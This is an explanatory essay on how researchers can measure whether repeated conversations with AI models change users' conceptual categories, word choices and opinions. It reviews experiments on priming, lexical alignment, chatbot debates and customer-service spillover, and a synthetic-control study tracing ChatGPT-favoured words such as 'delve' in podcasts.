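# Measuring shifts in users' conceptual categories after repeated AI conversations

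## What a change in categories is, and why opinion questions can miss it

A conceptual category is a grouping that a person uses to treat different things as the same kind. "Burnout" and "staffing problem" are examples. Someone who sees both a missed deadline and a resignation as a "staffing problem" will look for the same sort of remedy for each. People learn such categories from teachers, colleagues and newspapers, and frequent users of an AI system may learn some from it. Researchers who study AI's influence on users have more often asked whether a conversation changes what people agree with. But people's categories can change while their answers to opinion questions stay the same, so detecting the change requires other methods.

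Suppose a manager's team keeps missing deadlines, and she calls this a staffing problem. Over several weeks she discusses the delays with an AI assistant, which asks about late handovers and suggests clearer weekly updates, and by the end she calls it a communication problem. If she were asked before and after those weeks, "Do you support hiring more staff?", she could sincerely answer yes both times, since her small team could use another engineer. But when the next deadline slips, she schedules a meeting, whereas before she would have written a job advertisement. Anyone relying on the hiring question would conclude that the assistant had not influenced her.

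### Four outcomes

Her vocabulary has changed, but she may still sort delays exactly as before. People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words, which psycholinguists call lexical alignment, so she may have picked up "communication problem" from the assistant. If the phrase now covers exactly the cases that "staffing problem" used to cover, she has only renamed the category.

A user's categories show in how she sorts cases. A researcher can give her descriptions of twenty late projects, ask her to group them by cause, and find the category boundary, which is the point on a scale of cases where she stops applying one category and starts applying another. The boundary can move without her using any new words. For example, she might keep saying "staffing problem" but start applying it to a team that has enough people but whose members never talk to each other.

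Salience is how readily a consideration comes to mind and how much weight it gets, whatever the manager's view of it. She might start to notice handovers first when she reads a project report yet, when asked to go through the twenty projects, still group them as she always did. A consideration that is easy to recall can also carry little weight. Scheufele (2000) describes research on framing, which is describing a matter in a way that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what kind of problem it is. In that research, perceived importance accounted for much more of the framing effects than ease of recall did. A test of how fast "handover" comes to the manager's mind would therefore be a poor substitute for a test of how heavily she weighs it.

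Her stated opinion is the answer she gives when asked directly whether she supports something. It can also change while her categories stay the same. If the assistant showed her what recruitment costs, she might turn against hiring but still see the delays as a staffing problem, one she cannot afford to solve.

An experiment by Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977), reported in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, resembles the manager's case. They had 60 students name the background colours of slides while holding spoken words in memory. Some students heard "adventurous", "self-confident", "independent" and "persistent", and others heard "reckless", "conceited", "aloof" and "stubborn". In what they believed was an unrelated study, the students then read about a man named Donald, who had shot the Colorado rapids and was thinking of crossing the Atlantic in a sailboat. Among pilot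 readers, 43% had chosen a word like "adventurous" to describe him and 43% a word like "reckless". Of the ten students who had heard the favourable words and then had to characterise Donald, seven used mostly favourable traits and one used mostly unfavourable ones. Of the ten who had heard the unfavourable words, one used mostly favourable traits and seven used mostly unfavourable ones.

The students did more than repeat the words they had heard. About 55% of the trait words they chose were synonyms of those words, such as "daring" or "loner", and the pattern held when the researchers left out the repeated words. Other students heard equally flattering or unflattering words that did not fit Donald, such as "neat" or "clumsy", and showed no such effect, so a general good or bad mood is an unlikely explanation. Yet when the twenty students who had heard fitting words rated how desirable a person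 Donald was, on a scale from −5 to +5, the two groups averaged 0.0 and 0.2. That rating was the nearest thing in the experiment to an opinion question, and a researcher who had asked only for it would have missed the effect.

The Donald experiment had only ten people per group, and experiments of this type have a poor record. In 2021, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues repeated a famous related experiment in 29 laboratories with about 4,700 participants, reported in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. Participants unscrambled sentences about aggressive acts, which was supposed to make them judge an ambiguous man as more hostile, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers measured ratings given straight away, which had shown no difference in the Donald experiment either, so they did not test whether priming changes which traits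 people choose themselves. Still, the Donald experiment is better evidence that categorisation and evaluation are separate measurements than that a few overheard words reliably change how people categorise things.

### Easier to recall, or learned

Hearing a word makes the matching category easier to retrieve for a while. Higgins and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect lasted up to ten minutes. If the manager closes the chat and immediately writes a status report, she may use "communication problem" only because she has just read the phrase. If she had learned the category, she would still classify an unfamiliar delay as a communication problem next month, without the assistant.

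Psychologists who study teaching have long distinguished learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer to new contexts, and performance as the temporary fluctuations visible during or right after training. Each can occur without the other. In a classic experiment they review, rats wandered through a maze without reward for ten days and showed little sign of learning. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there all along. A test during or just after a conversation can therefore pick up a phrase that the manager will forget by evening, or miss a category that the manager has learned but has had no occasion to use.

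*A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which deals with physiotherapy and medical education, separates the tests that researchers can use:

- A test immediately after practice measures performance, which may be temporary.
- A retention test comes after a rest, usually of hours or days, so that passing effects can fade.
- A transfer test puts the learner in a different situation, often at a later date.

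In a retention test, the manager would judge the same missed deadlines again a week later. In a transfer test, she would judge a new case, such as a supplier who delivers late. The students in the Donald experiment came back after 10 to 14 days and rated him again. Across all 40 who had heard words that fitted him, ratings now averaged 1.0 after the favourable words and −0.8 after the unfavourable ones, a difference that had been small and unreliable at first. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the students had initially corrected for their own one-sided descriptions. The delayed result is evidence that the students' judgement of Donald lasted, but nobody asked them about a new person, so we don't know whether they had become readier to see recklessness in general.

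The later test must also be done without the AI. If the manager sorts with the assistant open, nobody can tell which choices are the manager's own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who judged news items as real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised accuracy on it by 21 percentage points on average. But when the same people judged new items on their own just after the chat, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The assisted answers alone would have shown a steady benefit. The cause of the decline is less clear, because everyone in the study used the chatbot and there was no comparison group. Unaided accuracy at the start of each session, before any chat, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant, and Rani and colleagues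 suggest fatigue within the session as a possible cause of the sharper drop. They measured a skill rather than categories, but the timing problem is the same. An effect that is still present in a later task done without the AI is a carry-over, and only a carry-over might be learning.

### Random assignment, comparison and effect size

Even a lasting change in the manager might not be due to the assistant. She may have read a book on teamwork, or thought harder about the delays because she was describing them every week. Random assignment addresses the first possibility because chance decides which of many managers get the assistant, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. What the comparison group does instead determines which other explanations the experiment can exclude. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) randomly assigned people either to have a spoken conversation about feminism with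 one of three versions of an AI or to record their own views without an AI. Because the comparison group also had to put its thoughts into words, reflection alone is a less likely explanation for a difference between the groups.

Researchers also need to ask both groups the same questions in the same form. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated earlier studies of which business problems managers notice and found that managers perceive more broadly when encouraged to identify more problems. A manager asked for the main cause of a delay may therefore seem to think more narrowly than one who can list five causes.

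Researchers often measure the difference between two groups with a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically differ. Suppose half of 200 managers get the assistant, and a month later each manager sorts 20 descriptions of late projects. Those who had the assistant put an average of 11 under "communication problem", and the others put 9. If the standard deviation is 4 in both groups, d is (11 − 9) / 4 = 0.5, which is medium by a common convention that treats 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average manager in the assistant group would be above about 69% of the comparison group. The two groups could still give identical answers about hiring, with a d of 0.

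An estimate of d is usually reported with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. McCarthy and colleagues found a d of 0.09 in their close replication, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.22, and 0.05 in a looser one, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.15. These narrow intervals are strong evidence against a medium-sized effect of that procedure.

### Debates with 266 people on 50 topics

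Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 adults in the United States and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Participants rated their agreement and wrote their reasons. One group then debated the topic for at least ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. Another group debated a personalised version that also had their background details and initial opinion. The comparison group read a single opposing statement, could search the web and spent at least ten minutes reflecting. Everyone then rated and explained their opinion again. The outcome was how far their rating moved on a five-point scale, in either direction.

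| Group | People | Average change in opinion | Standard deviation | d against reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 83 | 0.747 | 1.080 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.869 | 1.159 | 0.11 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.927 | 1.303 | 0.15 |

The values of d were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives a total of 259 after exclusions. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from that of reading, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that opinions barely shifted.

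That conclusion is only about the extra effect of chatting. People in all three groups moved by three quarters of a point or more, though some of that is probably the ordinary inconsistency of answering the same question twice, which a measure that ignores direction counts as change. The comparison group's statement also came from a language model, so if AI-written text changed how people saw GPS trackers, it could have done so in all three groups, and the comparison would not show it. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard chatbot's extra effect was 0.122 points with a standard error of 0.174, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.46, and nearly half a point on a five-point scale would not be trivial. Jiang and colleagues think that the design, with about five people per topic and one short debate each, contributed to the modest shifts.

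The 266-person result does not show that chatbots generally leave opinions unchanged. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which covers 4,088 conversations with six language models, participants' beliefs shifted across a broad range of topics.

The study doesn't support any conclusion about categories, because it didn't measure them. A participant could have begun by seeing GPS trackers as a safety matter, ended by seeing them as a privacy matter, and marked the same number both times. This is easy to imagine because the chatbots moved towards the participant's side during the debates, by 1.19 points on average in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. An assistant that comes to agree with the manager about hiring can still describe her delays as a communication problem, and she has less reason to dispute that description when the assistant is on her side. The study is also limited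 by its timing, because participants gave their final ratings right after a single debate, whereas the manager talked to her assistant for weeks. Her situation is closer to that in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations.

The participants' written reasons could have helped reveal changes in category, but Jiang and colleagues classified messages and opinions by stance and persuasion strategy, not by the kind of problem the writer took the topic to be. One exchange illustrates what such an analysis might find. In a debate about online age checks, the chatbot suggested that a third-party organisation could monitor them and asked what criteria it should meet. The participant listed requirements for "a well-vetted third party", adopting the chatbot's way of posing the problem. This participant also moved towards supporting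 the checks, so the opinion question would have detected a change. It would have missed anyone who adopted the idea of a third-party monitor but kept the same rating.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used a related kind of coding. Researchers labelled the main values in people's written reasons before and after a chatbot conversation, and counted a case as reframing when new values appeared or the main one changed. With one of the chatbots, 71 of 176 liberal participants (40.3%) reframed their reasons. Some people might change their reasons anyway when asked to write them a second time, so estimating the chatbot's effect requires a comparison group that rewrites its reasons without one.

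## Picture games and customer service: do people keep the AI's words?

New vocabulary is the easiest of the possible changes in the manager's case to measure, because a researcher can record her speech and count words. Psycholinguists have long asked whether adopting a new word also changes how people think of the thing it names. In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark reported experiments in which pairs of people matched picture cards by describing them to each other. When the cards showed several kinds of shoe, partners settled on precise names such as "pennyloafer". They often kept the precise name later, when only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough. Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement on how to think of an object as well as what to call it. They also argued that a pact holds only between the partners who made it, which other researchers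 dispute.

People can repeat a partner's word without any pact. *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a study of how listeners understand such names, distinguishes pacts from precedent, where a person reuses a word only because it has gone with that object before. The manager could say "communication problem" to the assistant for either reason. If pacts are specific to partners, she might drop the phrase with her colleagues even though she sincerely saw the delays that way during the chat. If she uses it with them, that might only be habit.

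### Alignment with computers

Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, ran five experiments in which participants alternated between picking the picture that matched a partner's description and naming a picture themselves. Some participants believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a computer, but every reply came from a script. In both text and speech, participants tended to repeat the partner's word. They did so more when they believed the partner was a computer, especially if the researchers had presented it as less capable. Because the replies were scripted, the difference must come from what participants believed. People seem to choose words they expect a limited machine to understand.

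Speech experiments described in *Let's Talk about Dialogue* did not show this pattern. People rated a robotic voice as less competent than a more human-sounding one, yet they aligned equally with both, and no more with computers than with people. The paper attributes this to priming, in which hearing a word makes it easier to retrieve, whoever said it. *Linguistic alignment between humans and computers*, a theoretical discussion, makes a similar distinction between mechanisms inside the language system, which work regardless of what people believe about their partner, and mechanisms that depend on those beliefs.

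These explanations lead to different predictions about carry-over. If people say "mug" to help a limited machine, they have no reason to say it to a colleague an hour later, but if they say it because the word comes easily, they may say it to anyone, at least until the priming fades. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, a researcher has to check people's word choices again without the AI.

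### A picture game with 496 people

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues did this in an experiment added to the 2026 version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which also traces words that ChatGPT uses especially often through podcasts. They preregistered the experiment, filing the design and planned analysis in advance, and recruited participants online. After exclusions, 496 remained.

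The experiment used 18 pairs of everyday synonyms: six pairs of nouns such as "cup" and "mug", six of verbs such as "fix" and "repair", and six of adjectives such as "shiny" and "glossy". Yakura and colleagues picked pairs in which both words were familiar and neither was clearly more formal. Each participant dealt with nine of the pairs, and chance decided whether the chatbot used one set of nine words or the nine alternatives. Each session then had four stages:

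1. In the game itself, the participant looked at six pictures and questioned a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, to find out which picture it was describing. Hidden instructions made the chatbot use its assigned words and never copy the participant's alternative. After each guess the participant learned the answer and described the correct picture aloud. There were 12 rounds, and each assigned word came up in four of them.
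2. For three minutes the participant solved unrelated arithmetic and visual problems.
3. The participant described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. Between them the pictures contained all nine of the things, actions and qualities from the game.
4. For each of nine pictures, the participant chose which of the two words they would rather use.

| Stage | Chatbot's word | Other word |
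|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| New pictures, after the distraction | 58% | 23% |
| Forced choice | 63% | 37% |

In the spoken descriptions, the percentages don't add up to 100 because people could use both words or neither. If the chatbot had no influence, the two columns should be about equal, since each word was the chatbot's word for about half of the participants. The gap was 44 percentage points during the game and 36 afterwards, which Yakura and colleagues calculated before rounding, so about four fifths of the effect remained after the distraction and the change of pictures. In the forced choice, no influence would mean 50%, so the chatbot shifted about 13 in every 100 choices. The effect is smaller than in speech, perhaps because seeing both words side by side reminds people of the one they normally use.

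After the new pictures, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 (3.0%) had noticed its unusual word choices. Yakura and colleagues infer that the shift was implicit rather than deliberate. This seems likely, although they asked only about the chatbot's words, not the participants' own.

People who adopt a word only to help a limited machine should drop it when they speak to someone else. Most of the effect remained, so priming or learning explains the result better than a wish to help the machine. But the imagined listener was going to play the same game, and some participants may have treated the chatbot's words as the game's vocabulary. A description for a friend outside the experiment would have been a stricter test.

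The delay was also only three minutes, and priming can last up to ten. Yakura and colleagues describe the result as entrenchment, a strengthening of the word in long-term memory, but concede that a single session captures only an early signal. Their experiment is strong evidence that a short chat changes which words people say a few minutes later, but it doesn't show whether participants still said "mug" the next morning.

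### Interviews after customer service work

In the picture game, people had to name the same things the chatbot had named. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, looked for the AI's words in freer speech. They had 97 people, mostly students, at an American university answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of ChatGPT, which a hidden instruction made either warm and empathic or formal and attentive to company policy. Afterwards, an experimenter who did not know which version each person had used interviewed them face to face for about five minutes. The questions covered the work, such as what approach a customer service team should agree on.

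Many of the words in the interviews would match ChatGPT's anyway, since anyone who has just answered complaints will talk about responses and issues. To estimate how much overlap the task itself produces, Riedl and colleagues used counterfactual exposure, which is the AI text that a participant in the other group saw. "Please" and "response" were common in both groups' texts. But "sorry" appeared in the texts of 35 people in the empathic group and 3 in the formal group, while "regarding" appeared in the texts of 3 people in the empathic group and 32 in the formal group.

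They compared the real and the counterfactual overlap with a permutation test. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are four participants. The empathic texts contain "sorry", "understand", "frustrating", "customer" and "help". The formal texts contain "policy", "report", "regarding", "customer" and "help".

| Participant | Says in the interview | Words shared with the text they saw | Words shared with the other group's text |
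|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (empathic) | "I'd tell the customer I'm sorry and I understand." | 3 | 1 |
| Ben (empathic) | "I'd help the customer, because waiting is frustrating." | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe (formal) | "I'd help the customer and follow the policy." | 3 | 2 |
| Dev (formal) | "I'd say sorry and help the customer." | 2 | 3 |

The four participants share 11 words with the texts they saw, an average of 2.75, and 8 with the other group's texts, an average of 2.00. Most of the overlap would therefore have occurred without that particular version of ChatGPT. A permutation test can check whether the 3 extra words could be due to chance. If the version made no difference, it would be arbitrary which text counts as the one a person saw, so the two numbers in any row could be swapped. Four rows give 16 combinations of swapping and not swapping. In 4 of them, including the real one, the first column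 of numbers totals 11 or more. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the version made no difference, is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, but four people are too few to show whether the version had an effect.

With 97 people there are too many combinations to list, so Riedl and colleagues ran 2,000 random shuffles, drawing a new counterfactual text for each person every time. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the text the speaker had seen and 2.79 with a counterfactual text (p = 0.0185). The result was nearly the same when they left out utterances that mentioned the AI (p = 0.021).

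The effect is probably real but small. The difference is 0.21 words per utterance, or one extra word in about five utterances. Riedl and colleagues describe it as "roughly one additional word" in a typical utterance of 20 words, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Their description follows a regression that adjusts for utterance length and differences between speakers, and that estimates the increase at 16% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 36%). But 16% of 2.79 words is only 0.45 words. A 16% increase would add a whole word only in utterances that already shared about six words with the counterfactual text, more than twice the average.

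It is also unclear why people said the extra words. The two groups had written different replies, and someone who has just apologised to five customers has good reason to say "sorry" when an interviewer asks about the work, even if they are no more likely to use the word elsewhere. Counterfactual exposure removes overlap that comes from the complaints, which were the same for everyone, but not overlap that comes from the replies, which differed in the same way as the AI's texts did.

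Riedl and colleagues treat the interviews as evidence of how people think about the task, and they could be right. Someone who has come to see a complaint as an upset person to comfort, rather than a case to document, would probably say "frustrating" more often. But a more direct check did not find such a change. Before and after using ChatGPT, participants wrote down strategies a customer service team should adopt. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and tested whether people who had used the same version ended up with more similar answers. They found no significant difference (p = 0.442). They also analyzed the direction in which each person's answer had moved, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.142 after correction for multiple testing). Riedl and colleagues warn that the answers were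 short and varied widely between people, so this check could have missed a real effect.

### Puzzle teams and a recorded assistant

The same paper includes an experiment in which 69 people in 20 teams worked for 40 minutes by video call on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. The teams had to work out what pattern set off each curse, for instance whether the gems on a chest were touching. Every five to seven minutes, they heard a clue from an "AI Puzzle Master", a series of recordings that could not respond to them. The clues were either helpful or unhelpful and the voice was either human or robotic, which made four conditions with five teams each.

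In the first 15 minutes, one team mentioned the gems seven times and called them "diamonds" each time. After the Puzzle Master said "gems", the team said "gem" in all eight mentions before the next clue. To see whether this was typical, Riedl and colleagues measured how much more often teams used the Puzzle Master's word for an object after a clue about it, and compared this with the change for objects the clue had not mentioned. For the five curses at the centre of the puzzle, use of the Puzzle Master's word rose by 6 percentage points on average. It rose by 15 points in teams that heard helpful clues in a human voice, and did not rise in teams that heard unhelpful clues in a robotic voice.

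For less central things such as the gems, use of the Puzzle Master's word rose by about 11 points in teams with unhelpful clues but fell by 16 points in teams with helpful ones. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people who distrust an AI resist its words for important things but still pick them up for minor ones. That might explain the rise, but not why teams with helpful clues used the word less.

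Teams also mentioned an object more after a clue about it than at other times (p < 0.001), which Riedl and colleagues call an effect on collective attention. Counting mentions is a reasonable way to measure salience in a conversation, but the clues here were instructions on where to look. A team that has just heard that the octopus curse depends on the distance between gems has an obvious reason to discuss the curse. A printed card would probably have done the same, and Riedl and colleagues accept that static instructions can have such effects. The Puzzle Master also stayed on the call throughout, so the study did not test whether the effect would last without it.

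Riedl and colleagues also gave the teams a questionnaire about shared mental models, meaning teammates' common understanding of their task and of what will happen next. Participants rated six statements, such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers measured how closely teammates' ratings agreed. The paper reports a significant difference between the four conditions (F(3,65) = 5.5, p = 0.041), but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The 65 degrees of freedom also indicate that the analysis treated the 69 people as separate observations, although agreement is a property of a team and there were only 20 teams. Even a sound result would reveal little about categories, because teammates can all be confident that their team has strategies and still disagree about which chests belong together.

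### Experiments that found little or selective alignment

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, had 312 people ask a chatbot for directions to an embassy on a fictional city map. Participants were randomly assigned a friendly or a direct version of the chatbot. The friendly version wrote longer messages with more positive words, and its users rated their satisfaction with the conversation about 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. But they did not detectably adopt its style. Their messages were not longer than the other group's, their style was no closer to that of the version they had used, and there was no clear sign that they had picked up its positive words.

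Derner and colleagues did find some selective alignment. In conversations where the chatbot used more numbers, personal pronouns or work-related words, the user tended to do so too. Of 37 types of word, 15 showed a reliable association between the chatbot's use and the user's, although the association for conjunctions was negative. We can't tell from these associations who influenced whom. If a user asks how many streets to cross, the chatbot will reply with a number, and both sides of the conversation will then contain numbers. The randomized comparison between the friendly and direct versions is better evidence about the chatbot's influence, and it showed almost no influence.

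This is less at odds with the picture game than it seems. In the map task, users asked questions and the chatbot gave directions, so the two rarely needed the same words, and they had eight minutes at most. In the picture game, people had to name the same things as the chatbot round after round, and the researchers counted nine specific words for each person instead of averaging over a whole style. The picture game is a better model for a manager who asks an assistant about delays and then describes them to her boss, while the map task is a better model for one who only asks it to find a meeting room.

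Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, even found that people followed an AI's words less closely than a person's. Twenty British participants played a game in which two players each write down a word, see both words, and try again until they write the same one. No word may appear twice. Games took 6.4 rounds on average with a human partner and 8.4 with GPT-4o. When people played with GPT-4o, they chose words less closely associated with their partner's previous word, as scored using ConceptNet, a database of links between concepts. Whether they believed the partner was a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

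Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards the player's word more than a person would, so players kept to their own words and let it adapt. GPT-4o's different vocabulary may also have made its words harder to match. Branigan and colleagues had found that beliefs about the partner matter, but the partners in their study followed a script and behaved identically, so only belief differed. In the word game, the partners' behaviour differed too, and twenty players are too few to rule out a modest additional effect of belief.

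*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) is more directly relevant to conceptual pacts. In a communication game, pairs of humans became more accurate and consistent over time while their messages got shorter, and so did pairs of AIs. Pairs of one human and one AI did not develop these conventions. When the researchers prompted the AI to write more like a person, the human-AI pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, but their accuracy and overlap in words still lagged behind. A pact requires both sides to adjust, and the chatbot in the picture game had orders never to adopt the participant's word, so participants who took up its word were closer to accepting an imposed name than to reaching an agreement.

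Results from everyday chats outside the laboratory are also mixed. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* analysed 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong and found that about 77% converged in meaning, while about 57% diverged in language. So people can take up a topic without taking up the wording. But convergence in meaning may only show that both sides kept to the subject. Separating that from influence would require something like the counterfactual texts that Riedl and colleagues used.

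### When a new word is a new category

Someone who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup" has probably changed nothing else. Yakura and colleagues deliberately looked for such pairs of words so that they could measure word choice alone. Similarly, one puzzle team trusted its helpful Puzzle Master but kept saying "heartbreak" for the curse that the clue called "quadruple bypass". Both names referred to the same curse, so the team could keep its own without losing anything, and switching would not have given it a new category.

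A person who starts saying "burnout" instead of "tired" may have changed categories as well as words. "Burnout" suggests that the job is the cause and that the remedy is less work or time off, rather than just sleep. It may also put an exhausted nurse in the same group as a cynical teacher who sleeps well. But people also use "burnout" loosely for any long week, so whether the category has changed depends on which cases the person now groups together and what they conclude about them.

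A researcher could adapt the picture game to find out. Two groups would discuss the same descriptions of worn-out employees with a chatbot that says "burnt out" to one group and "tired" to the other. A week later, without the chatbot, everyone would read 20 new descriptions, name each employee's problem and recommend either rest or a lighter workload. Suppose the first group writes "burnt out" for 12 employees and the second for 4, but both recommend a lighter workload for 8. Then the first group has adopted the chatbot's word but little else. If the first group instead recommends a lighter workload for 12 employees and the second for 8, the first group probably sees a different kind of problem. This could be true even of people who never write "burnt out", whom a word count would miss.

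Replacing "cup" and "mug" with words like these creates a new difficulty, because a chatbot that calls an employee burnt out is also making a claim about her. A user may accept the claim because it fits the description, or reject it because it doesn't. Nobody has a reason to argue about "mug", so the large effect in the picture game is a poor guide to how readily people would adopt "burnout". A user who accepts the claim about one employee might also still classify everyone else as before, so the later test has to be a transfer test.

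## Podcasts after ChatGPT: tracing new words in a whole population

The picture game showed that people repeat a chatbot's words minutes after a single session, but it did not show whether chatbots have changed how people talk in daily life. To find out, Yakura and colleagues searched podcasts published between 2017 and April 2026 for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". If many people took up its vocabulary, those words should have become more common in speech in the months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

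Yakura and colleagues chose speech because writers can paste "delve" from ChatGPT into a report without making it part of their vocabulary, while people talking without a script have to come up with the word themselves. Some podcasts are scripted, so the researchers tried to exclude those. From 1,407,131 English-language episodes, they kept the 931,450 in which at least two people took turns speaking. They then trained a classifier on 399 episodes that three listeners had rated for hesitations, filler words and self-corrections, and kept the 824,634 episodes it classified as spontaneous. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted talk probably remains.

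### Scoring words and building a control

To measure which words ChatGPT prefers, Yakura and colleagues took thousands of scientific abstracts by human authors and had three GPT models polish, improve or clarify them. For each word, they compared the share of abstracts that contained it before and after the rewriting. If p is that share, the odds of finding the word are p / (1 − p), and the word's GPT score is:

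GPT score = ln(odds in the rewritten abstracts) − ln(odds in the originals)

Suppose a word appears in 10 of 1,000 originals and in 200 of the 1,000 rewritten versions. Its odds rise from 10/990, or about 0.01, to 200/800, or 0.25. This is about a 25-fold increase, so the word's score is ln 25, or about 3.2. A word that is equally common in both sets scores 0. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so rewriting multiplied its odds by more than 50. Human raters may partly explain why models overuse such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that people chose abstracts with more of these words 52.4% of the time, and companies train models on ratings of this kind.

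Words become more or less common for many reasons, so a rise in "delve" after 2022 would not be enough to show that ChatGPT caused it. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the researchers used synthetic control. This method is best known for comparing places. For example, it has been used to compare California after a tobacco programme with a weighted average of other states.

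Here, other words take the place of the other states. Yakura and colleagues first excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who switch from "explore" to "delve" would make "explore" rarer. They also excluded words that GPT models clearly favour or avoid. From the rest they picked the 100 words whose frequency had been most similar to that of "delve" over the six years before the release, and combined them into a weighted average:

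control(t) = w₁ · y₁(t) + w₂ · y₂(t) + … + w₁₀₀ · y₁₀₀(t)

In this formula, y₁(t) is the logarithm of the share of episodes in month t that contain the first word, y₂(t) is the same for the second word, and so on. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights that made the control follow "delve" most closely in the months before the release. The largest weights were for "arc" (0.236), "dose" (0.198) and "convey" (0.161).

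After the release, the weights stay fixed, and the gap between "delve" and its control is the estimated effect. If the control predicts that 2% of episodes will contain "delve" and 2.88% do, the gap is 44%. Science and technology podcasts had an average gap of 44% between 13 and 18 months after the release. The table gives the results for each group of podcasts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

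| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| General sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology, borderline in business, and uncertain or absent elsewhere. By late 2025 it had disappeared everywhere. It is less certain whether "delve" is now rarer than it would have been without ChatGPT, because only the general sample's interval excludes zero, and only just (p = 0.05). Oddly, the largest falls came in the general sample and in sports, which had no clear rise to reverse. People may be avoiding a word they never adopted. The control, which was fitted to the years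 before 2022, may also have become less accurate three years later, making the late estimates less reliable than the early ones.

Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 words. Of the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their controls and 8 fell. Thirteen of the rises and two of the falls were clearly different from zero. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up after "delve" had dropped back. Words that GPT models avoided did not become noticeably rarer. In 360,445 talks from research institutions' YouTube channels, "delve" and several other favoured words also rose, although academics often write out their talks beforehand.

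### Placebo tests

Some gap between a word and its control will appear by chance. To see how large these gaps usually are, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT favoured it. For every word, they divided the average squared gap after ChatGPT's release by the average squared gap before it. "Delve" had the largest ratio of all 101 words. If the release had made no difference, the chance of "delve" ranking first would have been 1 in 101, so p is about 0.01, the lowest value this test can give.

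They also tested false release dates. For 28 dates more than 18 months before the real release, the 36 top-scoring words showed almost no change in trend on average. After the real release, use of these words rose much faster than before (p = 0.034). This makes it unlikely that GPT models had merely learned words that were already becoming fashionable in speech.

The placebo tests cannot rule out that some other event in late 2022 made the same words more common, though it is hard to think of one that would have that effect on "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" together. Yakura and colleagues also concede that ChatGPT might have affected the comparison words. The gap would then measure how much more ChatGPT affected the favoured words than the comparison words, rather than its whole effect.

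### A smaller speech study, and news in 34 languages

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) of Florida State University studied 1,326 episodes of 17 mostly unscripted podcasts, with equal numbers from each podcast before and after 2022. They tracked 20 words that language models overuse and, for comparison, 87 synonyms. The overused words rose in frequency by about 23% on average. The synonyms rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

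Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but the count went from about 31 to about 50, so the rise could be chance. "Realm" and "crucial", which models also overuse, became significantly rarer. "Align" became more common, but people who discuss AI have another reason to use it, since "alignment" is the usual name for making AI systems follow human values.

The comparison with synonyms is weaker than a synthetic control. If speakers replace "explore" with "delve", the synonym falls because the target rises, which exaggerates the difference. Although each podcast contributed equal numbers of episodes, Lex Fridman's supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so the results partly depend on who appeared on one show. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no counterfactual" and cannot definitively attribute the rise to language models.

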